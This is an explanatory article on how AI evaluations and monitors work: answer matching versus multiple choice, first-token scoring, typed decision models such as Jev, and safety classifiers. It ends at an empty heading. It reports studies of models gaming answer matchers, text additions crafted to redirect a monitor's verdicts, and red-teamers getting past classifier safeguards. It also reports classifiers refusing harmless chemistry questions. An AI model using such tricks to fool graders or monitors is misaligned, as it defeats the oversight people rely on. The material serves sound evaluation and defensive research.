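No program can check most answers in ordinary language, so two of the researchers graded about 800 responses each on MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. On questions that both considered specific enough and thought had only one right answer, recent models that compared responses with a reference answer agreed with a human about as well as the humans agreed with each other. Multiple choice and judges without a reference agreed with the humans much less. The humans also graded by comparing responses with the reference, so the result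 is strong evidence that models can compare answers, but it can't reveal errors in the reference answers.

Matching free answers cost no more than multiple choice across 17 models, even with DeepSeek-V3 as the matcher. Models wrote longer replies when given options, and the extra text cost about as much as running the matcher. The replies were longer because models often solved the problem first, found that their answer wasn't listed, and then tried again or went through the options one by one.

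The method also changed the model rankings. Several proprietary chat models, including GPT-4.1 nano and Claude 3.5 Haiku, moved up, while some open-weight models fell considerably. On GPQA Diamond, scores dropped by over 20%, and the best model tested scored about 60%. Newer models have since overtaken these, but changing the format could still reorder a leaderboard.

Chandak and colleagues didn't test whether a model could fool the matcher. *Gaming the Answer Matcher* (Khatore, Sridharan and colleagues, 2026) tested this by telling models to pad their answers, to list several possible answers when unsure, or to give the right answer first and contradict it later. These tricks mostly lowered scores. When models listed several answers on GPQA Diamond, at most 9% of responses changed from being marked wrong to being marked right under yes-or-no matching. When the matcher instead scored answers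 from 0 to 1, between 13% and 49% of responses scored higher, counting even the smallest gains. The choice of matcher affected scores more than the tricks did. Gemma 2 2B, for example, sometimes marked every answer correct.

These attacks used fixed instructions, so their results are weak evidence about a model that has learned through training what a particular matcher accepts. In either format, right-or-wrong grading also gives a lucky guess more credit than an honest "I don't know".

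### When the first token isn't the answer

Many multiple-choice evaluations record the option letter with the highest first-token probability, without using the text of the reply. This fails when the reply would begin with something else, such as "Sure" or a refusal, because the evaluation then compares the probabilities of letters that the model was unlikely to write first.

Wang and colleagues found mismatches on factual questions as well as opinion questions. For Llama 2 7B, the smallest Llama model they tested, the first token did not match the written answer on 51% of MMLU questions. The first-token method also understated the model's accuracy, at 35% compared with 41% for written answers. The prompt could also distort the result. When it included a sample item that ended "Answer: C", the first-token method gave C for about 85% of survey questions with Llama 2 70B, while the written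 answers were spread more evenly.

Newer models still have this problem. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a short note and a multiple-choice question, then asked how many of 100 readers who had only the note would answer correctly. The permitted replies were 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90, but Qwen3-4B started by answering the multiple-choice question instead. Its most likely first token was an answer letter in 118 of 120 prompts, and the five permitted numbers typically had a combined probability of about 10⁻¹⁵.

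The scoring program rescaled the five tiny probabilities to add up to 1, which hid this problem by making the output look like an ordinary forecast. Averaged over three Qwen3 models, these forecasts had an AUROC of 0.49, no better than guessing. Deleting the quoted question's instruction to reply with a letter stopped all three models from starting their replies with one. Alternatively, Guo and colleagues left the prompt unchanged and started the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about". This raised AUROC to 0.62, which is still weak, but the program was now scoring answers to the right question.

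One suggested check is to add up the probabilities of the permitted first tokens before rescaling. If the total is below 0.5, the model will probably write something other than a permitted answer. The check doesn't require correct answers, so an overseer can run it on every prompt. A low total is only a warning, though. In a test of confidence scores on trivia questions, "True" and "False" together had a median probability of at most 5 × 10⁻⁸, but comparing the two still gave an AUROC of 0.86.

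Researchers still measure values with first tokens. In *Representational Equality in Cross-country Value Simulation* (2026), the program requests the 20 most likely first tokens and keeps those that are option letters. If it finds no usable letter, it records an equal probability for every option. A model that was certain to refuse could therefore be recorded as evenly split between all the options.

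### Do forced choices reveal opinions?

Survey questions have no correct answer to check against, so it is harder to say which format is right. Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral 7B to respond to the 62 political propositions both by choosing from the listed options and by writing free text, such as a blog post, that took a clear side. On 19 propositions, GPT-3.5 mostly agreed in the multiple-choice format but mostly disagreed in free text. Mistral 7B did the same on 23.

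It never went from disagreeing to agreeing. This suggests that the questionnaire format made these models more inclined to agree, whatever the proposition. Free-text answers were not very stable either. Small changes to the request produced opposite positions on 13 propositions for GPT-3.5 and 10 for Mistral, compared with 23 and 14 in the multiple-choice format.

More recent comparisons cover many more models. In *STONIC*, Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026) gave models the same situations in three formats: rating possible responses one at a time, choosing between two responses, and writing a response. For each format, they ranked ten broad values, such as security and achievement, by how strongly each model seemed to favour them. The median correlation was 0.73 between the rankings from ratings and choices, 0.50 between those from choices and free text, and 0.43 between those from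 ratings and free text.

Some of the drop for free text may come from the scoring, since five methods of inferring values from the same texts often disagreed about which value was most prominent. Comparing ratings with choices avoids that problem. A model typically chose the response it had rated higher about 73% of the time, where chance would be 50%. So models have some consistent preferences, but one format is a poor substitute for another.

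The wording of a question affects models' answers in both formats. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, tested ten models on contentious issues in the US, the UK and Australia. They changed only the politically loaded terms in a question, for example from "undocumented migrants" to "illegal immigrants". Open-weight models switched sides in 16.9% of question pairs, and closed models in 4.2%. Loaded assumptions in the question affected free-text answers particularly strongly, so removing the answer options doesn't by itself reveal a stable opinion.

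The topic of the questions can matter as much as the format. Barmettler (*Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, 2026) gave 66 models a Swiss policy questionnaire and had them vote on actual Swiss referendums. The models leaned left on the questionnaire, but their votes were closest to those of centrist parties. An overseer who had seen only the questionnaire answers would have predicted the votes badly.

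*Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026) describes questionnaire answers as what a model says "when cornered into a forced choice". Allowing neutral answers is one way to test whether forcing the choice matters. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to compare pairs of values, such as privacy and truthfulness, and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". The models gave one of these neutral answers between 48% and 100% of the time, where a forced choice would have recorded a preference.

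Forced choices can still reflect a model's preferences. Mahajan and colleagues also made the models choose between two actions in concrete dilemmas, and ranked the values behind the chosen actions. For Llama 3.1 405B, the correlation between this ranking and the one from abstract comparisons was about 0.2 when both used forced choices. It rose to about 0.7 when the model could stay neutral in the abstract comparisons. So the preferences the model expressed when it could stay neutral predicted its forced choices in the dilemmas. The most natural explanation is that a forced choice reveals a preference where the model has one and creates the appearance of one where it doesn't, and the recorded answers look the same in both cases.

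Neutral answers can also mislead. Developers often train models to avoid taking sides, so "depends" may reflect that training even when the model would consistently favour one side in practice. When Mahajan and colleagues allowed neutral answers in the dilemmas too, many models gave so few definite answers that the correlation fell to about zero or below.

An overseer can partly distinguish forced answers that reflect a preference from those that depend on the setting by asking again with reordered options, different wording, and a neutral option. An answer that stays the same across these changes is decent evidence of a preference. If the answer changes, it is still evidence of what the model does when it has to choose in that particular setting, which may be what the overseer needs to know about an agent that can't avoid acting.

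### When multiple choice is good enough

Multiple choice is a natural format when the deployed system will also pick from a list. If a model's job is to allow or block commands, a test with the same two options measures its performance directly, although the names of the options can affect the result.

Multiple choice is also useful for questions that answer matching can't handle. Many exam questions make sense only with their options ("Which of the following…"), and others have several good answers. Chandak and colleagues removed such questions from MMLU-Pro, which eliminated more than half of the test, including especially many questions in law, psychology and history. A free-answer test built from the remaining questions would measure knowledge of those subjects less well.

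Shortcuts may do little harm to rough comparisons between models. Balepur and colleagues ranked ten models on 12 benchmarks, and the order didn't change when they removed the items with shortcuts. Removing items with several writing errors, such as unclear questions or implausible wrong answers, moved some models by up to two places. The models' scores ranged from 53% to 88%, so this result is less reassuring for choosing between two models with similar scores.

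To estimate how well a model answers without options, a test should have the model reason before it sees them. This works best for models that can then reply with a single letter. Raman and colleagues point out that reasoning models start reasoning again once the options appear, so these models can still exploit the options. Making "none of the above" the right answer to some of the questions partly remedies this.

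Large opinion surveys often have to use fixed options to keep costs down. *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the format because its experiments needed millions of responses, and longer free answers would have been impractical. Fixed options are reasonable for comparing how the same model responds under different conditions, but they are a weaker basis for claims about what a model believes, especially if each question was asked only once. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026), which tested eight models in 14 languages, concludes that a single pass through a political questionnaire is not enough.

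Multiple choice can also serve as a check on answer matching, because the wording of a model's answer can't sway a program that only compares letters. Chandak and colleagues suggest reporting both scores. If a model does well only when another model grades it, its answers may be fooling the grader.

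## Jev and other models that return only probabilities over listed options

Some deployed systems only pick from a list, and in September 2026 companies began releasing models built for that job. These typed decision models return a probability for each listed option and no text. They are cheap and fast enough to check every output of another system. But early studies have found little evidence that the format makes answers more accurate, and some of these models choose based on the options' names instead of their definitions.

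### Jev

TypeSafe AI, a company in San Francisco, released Jev in early access on 15 September 2026. A caller sends Jev a "state", the text or data to judge, and one or more questions. TypeSafe AI's *Introduction* describes three types of question. A Choice picks one option from a list, a Score places the state on a scale of ordered levels, and a Noul estimates the probability that a statement is true. Jev evaluates each question separately, so no answer can influence another. According to AI Engineer's *Jev CEO* (2026), version 1.14 added a fourth type, Box, which returns the coordinates of a rectangle around something in an image.

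Jevals' *What is Jev?* (2026) describes a support ticket from a customer whose payouts had failed three times in a week. Jev gave a probability of 0.97 that the billing team should handle the ticket, 0.89 that the customer needed a reply that day, and 0.07 that the customer wanted a refund. On a four-level scale from calm to angry, it gave 0.66 to "frustrated" and returned an expected level of 2.34. If the levels are numbered 0 to 3, nearly all of the remaining 0.34 must be on "angry" (2 × 0.66 + 3 × 0.34 = 2.34), which the label "frustrated" alone would not have shown. Jev took 0.45 seconds, while Gemini 3.8 Flash took 1.38 seconds to answer the same questions in text.

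TypeSafe has published little about how it trained Jev. In *Introducing System One Models and Jev*, Almeida (2026) names the training method, Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions, which aims to produce calibrated probabilities. Almeida also mentions a new architecture and a way of producing all the answers at once. But the architecture, training data and reward are not public, as Tang and Zheng point out, so outsiders can't tell which of them accounts for Jev's performance.

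Open models show one way to train for calibration. Two of those that Tang and Zheng describe use a Brier term, which penalises the squared gap between the model's probability and the outcome. If a statement is true with probability q and the model returns p, the expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is smallest when p = q. For q = 0.8, returning 0.8 costs 0.16 on average and returning 1 costs 0.20, so the model does best by not exaggerating.

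### Rivals

Other companies then released similar products, including Microsoft-Decision-1, Cloudflare's Clef and OpenAI's Decisions API. Clef is a fine-tuned version of the open-weight model Qwen3.8-27B, according to *Releasing the Inner Jev* (Geuter, Cheng and Alvarez-Melis, 2026). By late September, Tang and Zheng could name at least fifteen open systems with an interface like Jev's.

OpenAI built the Decisions API with GPT-6 Luna, one of its language models, and made it generally available on 22 October. OpenAI's *Build more responsive apps with the Decisions API* (2026) says the API is up to ten times faster than GPT-6 Luna through the company's standard interface. The API has three answer types, which correspond to Noul, Choice and Score. *OpenAI Makes Decisions API Generally Available With GPT-6 Luna* (2026) says one request can contain up to 400 questions. The document-storage company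 Box, an early user, found the API about five times faster at choosing where to send a document, with the same accuracy, but tested it on only 30 insurance certificates.

When OpenAI's Decisions API opened in beta, it cost 10 cents per million input tokens, compared with 4.2 cents for TypeSafe's Jev (Willison, 2026, *Release*). Neither company charges for output. At those prices, asking one question about each of a million 10,000-token transcripts would cost about $1,000 with the Decisions API and $420 with Jev.

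### Getting the same output from an ordinary model

An ordinary language model can return probabilities over listed options without any new training. Geuter and colleagues did this with several open-weight models by reading the scores of the answer letters:

1. Write the state, the question and the options into one prompt, with a letter in front of each option, and tell the model to reply with a single letter.
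2. Run the model once over the prompt. It computes a score, called a logit, for every token that could come next.
3. Keep the logits of the letters in use and ignore the rest.
4. Convert these logits into probabilities with the softmax function.

With z_k as the logit of letter k, the probability of option k is

p_k = exp(z_k / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T), summed over the listed options j

T is a temperature. At T = 1 the formula uses the model's logits unchanged, and a higher T makes the probabilities more even. Sampling temperature works the same way, but here the program does not sample, so T changes only the probabilities it returns.

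Suppose the options for a support ticket are A for billing, B for technical and C for sales, and the model gives them logits of 18, 12 and 6.

| Option | Logit | Probability at T = 1 | Probability at T = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, billing | 18 | 0.998 | 0.665 |
| B, technical | 12 | 0.002 | 0.245 |
| C, sales | 6 | 0.000006 | 0.090 |

At T = 6, dividing the logits by 6 gives 3, 2 and 1. Their exponentials are 20.1, 7.4 and 2.7, which add up to 30.2, so the probability of billing is 20.1 / 30.2 = 0.665. Billing is the top option at any temperature, so accuracy doesn't change. But an overseer who forwards tickets automatically at 0.9 or above would forward this one at T = 1 and give it to a person at T = 6.

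In temperature scaling, the developer takes questions with known answers and picks the T that gives the smallest average value of −ln p(correct answer), which penalizes confident errors heavily. For Gemma 4 31B, an open-weight model from Google, Geuter and colleagues got 6.0 for choice questions and 7.2 for yes/no questions. The unscaled probabilities were therefore far too confident.

This method depends on the model being likely to reply with a letter. That was a problem for the forecasts that Guo and colleagues examined, but not for the models in this study. Gemma 4 31B put 99.99% of its next-token probability on the available letters, and every model averaged over 99.4%.

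Geuter and colleagues compared the results with Jev's on OpenDecisions, their own test of 2,352 questions. The test score is the average of chance-corrected accuracy and calibration, each out of 100. Jev scored 80.1. Before fine-tuning, Gemma 4 31B scored 79.6 with temperature scaling and 72.9 without it. After fine-tuning on about 260,000 decisions, Gemma scored 89.0.

The near-tie between Jev and untrained Gemma is more convincing than the lead after fine-tuning. The team used OpenDecisions to choose some training settings, and about a tenth of the training questions came from the code that generated part of the test. On seven public datasets that the team kept out of training, average accuracy was 88.4% for untrained Gemma, 88.2% for the fine-tuned version and 88.0% for Jev. The fine-tuned model scored 85.9 to Jev's 77.1 on the public JevBench leaderboard, but it wrote out its reasoning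 on a small number of questions there. Jev led 92.9% to 89.5% on six standard tests of mostly general knowledge.

A model can match Jev without a special architecture, but it must already follow instructions well. With the same prompt, the instruction-tuned Gemma scored 78.9 and the base model scored 64.0.

The released software for serving the fine-tuned models moves any yes/no probability between 0.2 and 0.8 to the nearer of 0.199 and 0.801. This may be because JevBench's scoring has an abstention band for yes/no answers. With this setting, an overseer's rule that sends answers with probabilities near 0.5 to a person would never apply.

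### What the first 28 studies found

Tang and Zheng reviewed 28 papers on typed decision models from 19 to 24 September 2026. The models' tasks included detecting misbehaviour by AI systems, first-pass grading and counting events in crash reports. Nearly all the tests of Jev used the same version, within days of its release. Of the 27 papers that evaluated a model, 12 gave no confidence intervals or significance tests for their main results.

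Only five papers compared the accuracy of a typed decision model with that of an ordinary model's option probabilities, and they found little evidence that the format itself helps. In a test on scam calls, AUROC was 0.974 for three typed models combined and 0.950 for an ordinary readout from the same type of model, a difference that was not statistically significant. Jev was often less accurate than stronger language models. It was 5.8 percentage points less accurate than Gemini 3.1 Pro at judging what follows from a contract. On a set of social-science labelling tasks, it trailed the best model for each task by a median of 11.6 points on macro-F1, an accuracy measure that gives every class equal weight.

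Several papers found that Jev equalled larger models, but usually on tests too easy to separate them. In one, Jev and the models it was compared with all got 63 out of 63 contract checks right. That result shows that the models are good enough for those 63 questions, but not that they are equally good.

Speed and price are Jev's clearest advantages. A request typically took 0.15 to 0.45 seconds, and several studies reported fees tens to hundreds of times lower than those of the strongest models. How much an application saves depends on what Jev replaces. One research group found Jev about 70% cheaper than a DeepSeek model in one application and 1.7 times as expensive per call in another. Where many requests were repeats, storing earlier answers cut Jev's median speed advantage to less than a millisecond.

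According to TypeSafe's own account, as AI Engineer reports it, the recruitment company Jack & Jill replaced Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite with Jev for the first sorting of job candidates, and its token costs per 1,000 candidates fell from about 76 cents to 9. There was no sign of a loss in quality, since Jev's shortlists kept 94.6% of the candidates whom hiring managers later asked to meet, compared with 93.9% for Gemini's.

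Jev was better calibrated than most language models that stated their confidence in words, but worse than the best three. On one task about empathy, it was highly confident but performed little better than a guess based on how common each answer was. When it chose the wrong tool for an agent, its average confidence was 0.78. In an exploratory experiment, Jev gave probabilities for a series of numerical thresholds. The probabilities should only rise or only fall as the threshold increases, but in 25 of 48 groups of questions they moved in both directions.

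In one study, asking a separate Noul question about each option and rescaling the answers to add up to 1 gave much better calibration than asking a single Choice question. Jev rounds its probabilities to two decimals and never returned less than 0.01 in 2.4 million answers, so an overseer looking for something that occurs once in 10,000 cases can't tell a 0.5% probability from a 0.001% one.

Someone who wants a particular verdict can often get it by adding text. In one study, a search for additions that would change Jev's verdict but not the right answer found ones that redirected 61.4% of the decisions Jev had originally got right. A neutral addition redirected only 2.2%. An ordinary document is unlikely to contain such an addition by chance, but a system that gains from passing the check has a reason to look for one.

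### Answering without written reasoning

A typed decision model must answer in one pass, without first writing out its reasoning. TypeSafe AI advises developers to ask only what a knowledgeable person could judge in a few seconds, and to split harder questions into separate ones. For example, Jev might estimate the probability that a customer is asking for a refund, while ordinary code checks eligibility and applies the refund limit.

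Splitting works well when code can handle the other parts, but less well when several parts are uncertain. Suppose a reply breaks a policy only if it names a private person and also reveals their address, and Jev gives these conditions probabilities of 0.8 and 0.7. If the conditions are independent, both hold with probability 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56. But depending on how they are related, the probability could be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7. With a threshold of 0.6, the two answers don't settle whether to flag the reply, even if both are perfectly calibrated. The overseer could ask about both conditions in one question, but then the model has to combine them in a single pass.

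Geuter and colleagues measured how much written reasoning can help. When their fine-tuned Gemma gave an uncertain answer, the original Gemma wrote up to 512 tokens of reasoning. The fine-tuned model then answered again with this reasoning in its input, and the software averaged its two answers.

| Share of questions with reasoning | OpenDecisions score | Accuracy part | Calibration part |
|---|---|---|---|
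| None | 89.0 | 83.5 | 94.5 |
| 16.5% | 92.5 | 89.4 | 95.7 |
| 50% | 94.1 | 93.3 | 94.9 |

Reasoning on the sixth of the questions where the model was least confident brought more than two thirds of the total gain. The average decision took 58 milliseconds without reasoning and about two seconds when half the questions used it. These figures come from the team's own test, which overlaps with the training data, but the overlap is less of a worry here than in the comparison with Jev because the figures compare versions of one system.

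In an early study of Jev, Tang and Zheng list multi-step arithmetic and deciding whether an agent should call a tool at all among its weaknesses. They suggest that the lack of intermediate steps could be the cause, but no study has isolated this effect in Jev.

### A verdict without an explanation

Rao (2026), in *Decision models like Jev don't explain their answers*, points out that an ordinary language model's text often contains the reasoning behind its conclusion. A typed decision model returns only numbers, so a reviewer has no written reasoning to read.

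Suppose a model gives a transcript a probability of 0.83 of being unsafe. An auditor can't tell from this number whether the model reacted to a dangerous instruction, an alarming word in a harmless story, or the name of the option. The auditor therefore can't tell what to fix when a verdict is wrong, or whether a correct verdict rests on a reason that will hold in the next case. A person whose post or job application the system rejected gets no explanation they could contest.

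A written explanation is imperfect evidence too, because a model can give reasons that did not determine its answer. But an auditor can check its claims. If the explanation cites a threat in the third paragraph and there is no such threat, the auditor has found an error without knowing the correct verdict.

Even without explanations, an auditor can change one part of the input at a time and see which changes move the probability. Jev's low price makes this practical on a large scale. The overseer has to store the exact input, the wording of the options and the model version so that the auditor can use them. The overseer should also store the original answer, because Jev can answer the same request differently. In one study that Tang and Zheng reviewed, 4 of 510 labels changed on an identical repeat.

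### Exchanging the definitions

*Type-Safe Is Not Error-Free* (Sun, Shi and colleagues, 2026) used this approach to test whether typed decision models follow their options' names or definitions. The study covered Jev and two small open models, Laya and Open-Jev. Jev and Laya answered the same 1,200 two-option Choice questions about whether an invoice matched an order, an agent's log needed human review, a security alert was genuine, or a customer needed a human agent.

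Sun and colleagues asked a model to judge an agent's log by choosing between "no", defined as "No human attention is warranted", and "yes", defined as "A human should inspect this run". They then swapped the definitions, so that "yes" meant that no human attention was needed, and stated the new pairing in the prompt. The wording of the question, the log, the two names and the two definitions stayed the same. A model that follows the definitions should pick the same definition as before and therefore return the other name. The researchers counted a decision as flipped if the model picked a different definition.

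They repeated this with other pairs of names. The pairs 0/1 and A/B were the controls, since neither name suggests an answer.

| Option names | Laya, decisions flipped | Jev, decisions flipped | Laya's AUROC before | Laya's AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes/no | 76.9% | 32.5% | 0.938 | 0.232 |
| false/true | 49.7% | 31.9% | 0.962 | 0.577 |
| absent/present | 47.8% | 15.2% | 0.945 | 0.543 |
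| negative/positive | 48.3% | 4.2% | 0.826 | 0.758 |
| rejected/accepted | 45.8% | 13.8% | 0.908 | 0.636 |
| 0/1 | 6.5% | 2.1% | 0.942 | 0.924 |
| A/B | 6.0% | 1.7% | 0.942 | 0.941 |

When the options were named yes and no, Laya's answers mostly didn't follow the new definitions. Jev was less affected, but its AUROC still fell from 0.815 to 0.581, close to guessing. Random variation can't explain this drop, since at most 1.3% of Jev's decisions changed between two identical runs on 300 questions.

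Random strings such as "xg6a6" and "e97ce" gave flip rates of 6.9% for Laya and 2.0% for Jev, about the same as the neutral names. So the models can handle a new pairing of names and definitions, but they go wrong when the name already has a meaning that competes with the definition. Laya had returned yes/no and false/true as answers in training, and these pairs flipped more decisions on average than the three pairs it had never returned.

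No sensible developer would define "yes" as "no attention needed", so the swap exaggerates the danger, but milder conflicts between an option's name and its definition are common. Suppose an overseer defines "unsafe" as "would give real help to someone planning an attack". A lurid thriller scene with no usable detail is safe under this definition, but it resembles what people usually call unsafe. A model that follows the name will flag it despite the definition.

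### Why thresholds and format checks don't help

After the swap, Laya's AUROC with yes/no names was 0.232, below the 0.5 of random guessing, so cases that met the condition usually scored lower than cases that didn't. For example, if two logs that need review score 0.2 and 0.3, and two harmless logs score 0.6 and 0.8, a threshold of 0.5 flags only the harmless logs. Any threshold low enough to catch a log that needs review also flags both harmless ones. Neither moving the threshold nor temperature scaling fixes this, because neither changes the order of yes/no scores.

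An overseer could raise Laya's AUROC from 0.232 to 0.768 by replacing each score p with 1 − p, but would need correct answers to know that the ranking was reversed. The same correction would wrongly reverse the ranking wherever the names and definitions agree. It wouldn't help with Jev, because exchanging the definitions removed most of Jev's ability to rank without reversing its ranking.

A format check can't detect the problem. The softmax covers only the listed options, so a typed decision model always returns one of them. Almeida correctly presents this as a guarantee that Jev makes no type errors. In Sun and colleagues' experiment, the rate of type errors was 0% in every condition, including the one where most of Laya's decisions flipped. That rate results from how the software builds its output and doesn't show whether the decisions are right.

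The simplest remedy is to give the options neutral names, such as 0 and 1, and put their whole meaning into the definitions. On the ordinary, unswapped questions, this lowered Laya's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on positive and on negative cases) from 87.2% to 83.7%. That small loss is acceptable where the definitions contain a rule that descriptive names don't convey.

But names that look neutral may not be neutral for every model. Swapping the definitions of A and B flipped 26.0% of Open-Jev's decisions, compared with 19.5% when the options were named yes and no. On questions with three to sixteen options, replacing the original names with letters cut Laya's accuracy from 56.4% to 27.8%. Laya was already weak on those questions, so this result is only a reason to test new names before relying on them.

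### Where the effect comes from

An October follow-up, *Labels Override Definitions in Jev-Style Typed Decision Models* (Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram, 2026), traced the effect to a small detail of the software. The researchers studied three versions of Laya and another open model, VON. On three public classification tasks, the Laya version that Sun and colleagues had tested was 84.9% accurate when given both the names and definitions of the options, and 85.6% accurate when given only the names. When letters replaced the names, so that only the definitions were informative, it was 79.7% accurate. So Laya could use the definitions, but made little use of them when a meaningful name was available.

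In the next test, the rule appeared only in the options' definitions. For example, a support ticket might deserve escalation only if the customer was on the Enterprise plan and wanted a refund. Laya was 74.2% accurate when the options were called "escalate" and "hold", and 89.3% when they were called A and B. Ordinary, well-chosen names lowered accuracy even though they agreed with the definitions.

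VON gave the same answers whatever the names were, because its software sends the model only the definition and uses the name to report the answer. Laya's software puts the name in front of the definition in the model's input. Azizi and colleagues changed the one expression that controls this in both programs, without changing the models. When the names were removed from Laya's input, its answers no longer depended on them at all, and its accuracy on the escalation test rose to 89.1%. When the names were added to VON's input, its accuracy on the classification tasks fell from 85.1% to 22.8% when names contradicted definitions.

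Changing the software in both directions gives much stronger evidence than comparing two models that differ in many ways. It is also evidence that the problem doesn't come from the part of a typed decision model that replaces text generation. Ordinary language models have no such part, but Qwen2.5-7B also did better on the escalation test when the names were letters (90.9% against 78.9%). Azizi and colleagues didn't test Jev, whose software is closed, so the cause of its flips is still unknown.

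Leaving out the names lowered Laya's accuracy from 84.9% to 80.7% on the ordinary classification tasks, where a name such as "positive" is informative. A meaningful name therefore helps when the definition only restates it. If the definition contains a policy that the model couldn't guess from the name, as in most safety checks, the name should be neutral. With the letter readout, a caller can do this by writing only the definition after each letter.

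Users can test for this effect by asking the same question twice with different names and the same definitions, then comparing the probabilities. The test doesn't require known correct answers or access to the model's weights. If a model's output varies between identical runs, as Jev's does, one pair of calls isn't enough. The user then has to compare how often decisions change when the names change with how often they change when the same question is repeated exactly.

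If the names can't be changed, running the model again with neutral names can still identify doubtful cases. The two runs gave different answers for 19% of Laya's decisions on the escalation test, and accuracy on the rest was 89.2%. Telling the model to ignore the names raised accuracy by only 1.4 percentage points.

Low confidence is an unreliable sign that Laya's answer is wrong. On the classification tasks, Laya's confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.81 under ordinary names and 0.24 when names contradicted definitions. In the second case, only 13.6% of the answers were right, and the most confident answers were the most likely to be wrong, so an overseer who reviewed only low-confidence answers would accept them unchecked.

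Neutral names also don't help with negated questions. When Azizi and colleagues put "Is it false that" in front of yes/no questions, the correct answers reversed but the probabilities barely changed. Laya's accuracy fell from 64.2% to 35.8%, and VON's from 73.8% to 26.3%. A check worded as "Is it false that this request is authorised?" may therefore approve the requests it should stop, so developers should phrase such questions positively.

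## Screening conversations for harmful or misaligned behaviour

A company that runs a chatbot may handle millions of conversations a day, so it needs a fast, cheap check to decide which ones to block or review. Anthropic and OpenAI have deployed classifiers that look for a narrow set of severe harms, such as help with biological weapons. Misbehaviour by the model itself, such as flattery or deception, is harder to screen for. In a test of Jev on 44 benchmarks, its answers to a single general question ranked conversations well for most kinds of misbehaviour. But the probabilities often didn't work well with a standard threshold, and some failures depended on facts that the conversation didn't contain.

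### How deployed classifiers work

Meta's Llama Guard, an early safety classifier from 2023, is a language model fine-tuned to label a conversation as safe or unsafe under a fixed list of harms. Software can use the probability it gives to "unsafe" as a score, but each call scores only one label, as Guo, Deng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Just Ask Jev*.

Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers originally checked the prompt and the reply separately. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced this pair with an exchange classifier, which judges the reply together with its prompt. A reply can look harmless alone and still be a harmful answer to a particular question. The exchange classifier cost about 50% more to run, so the team then built a cheaper version in two stages:

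1. A linear probe, which is a weighted sum of the chatbot's internal activations, scores the exchange while the chatbot writes. It costs almost nothing because the chatbot computes these activations anyway.
2. If the probe's score passes a threshold, a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the exchange and gives its own score.
3. The system combines the two logits and refuses if the result is high enough:

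z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

If the probe gives a logit of 2 and the classifier gives −4, the combined logit is 1.1 − 1.8 = −0.7, or a probability of 0.33. The classifier's score can therefore correct a false alarm from the probe. Since a flag from the probe leads only to a second check, the probe can flag far more than the system refuses. In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, the probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

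The probe has to give a score after every token, but each training conversation has only one label. Suppose two replies open with the same harmless paragraph, and only one of them goes on to something dangerous. Ordinary training would push the score for the shared paragraph towards 0.5, because half the conversations that contain it have the label "harmful". Cunningham and colleagues instead weight the loss at position t in proportion to

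exp(z_t / τ)

where z_t is the probe's logit averaged over the latest 16 tokens and τ is a temperature, which they set to 1. Positions that the probe considers harmless get almost no weight, so it can call the opening paragraph harmless without a penalty. A confident alarm anywhere in a harmless conversation gets a large weight, which is appropriate because one alarm is enough to cut off the reply.

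### What the published error rates measure

The 0.05% is the share of all traffic that the system would refuse, not its false positive rate. Because nearly all traffic is harmless, the false positive rate can't be much above 0.05%, but many of the refusals could still be wrong. If one request in 10,000 were harmful and the system refused all of those, four out of five refusals would be mistakes.

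An average over all traffic can also hide high error rates for particular users. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), which described the original system, reported false positive rates of 1.50% on MMLU chemistry questions and 26.05% on the harder GPQA chemistry questions. A research chemist could therefore get refusals that other users rarely see. Larger classifiers generally made fewer of these errors. Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than a separate classifier did.

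False negatives are harder to measure because attackers adapt. Testers made about 198,000 attempts to get past the new system and found one method that drew detailed answers to most of eight forbidden questions, but none that worked on all eight. The older design had 13 such failures in 695,000 attempts, so the new system's failure rate was about a quarter as high, though this estimate rests on a single failure. If the new system were as weak as the old one, testers would have found 3.7 failures on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The evidence that the new system uses less computation is much firmer, since it needs only 3.5% as much as the older design.

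OpenAI also uses two stages, according to its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). A fast classifier decides whether a conversation concerns biology and chemistry, or cybersecurity. If it does, a reasoning model works out which category of threat the reply belongs to, if any, and blocks high-risk replies. For the two larger GPT-5.6 models, classifiers that read internal activations can also pause a reply while another check runs. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes a similar combination of trained refusals, classifiers and later detection of abuse for GPT-6 Astra.

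On a test set built to be difficult, the GPT-5.6 system caught 94.8% of high-risk biology cases and 80.6% of high-risk cybersecurity cases, but these rates don't carry over to ordinary traffic. They also don't measure false alarms, since a system that blocked every conversation would catch 100%. In cybersecurity, the UK AI Security Institute found ways around the safeguards in every round of testing, often within hours. Its testers could see the monitor's reasoning and verdicts, which an ordinary attacker can't. OpenAI worked to block the methods they reported, but the institute expected further testing to find similar ones.

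### Writing the policy at run time

A classifier that learns its definition of harm in training needs retraining when the policy changes. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard, an open-weight reasoning model, instead reads the policy with the content, then gives a label and its reasoning. *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends this approach for subtle policies, for risks with few labelled examples, and for cases where a good explanation matters more than speed.

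Flexibility lowers accuracy and increases computing time. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) reports that when labelling content under several policies at once, the larger model got every label right for 46.3% of inputs, compared with 43.2% for the general-purpose GPT-5 Thinking. Accuracy on each policy could be much higher, since 86% accuracy on each of five policies would give about the same result if errors were independent. But OpenAI found that classifiers trained on tens of thousands of good labelled examples can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that the model takes too much time and computing power to run on everything. Its written reasoning can also misstate the policy, so a reviewer should check it against the original.

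### Testing Jev on ten kinds of failure

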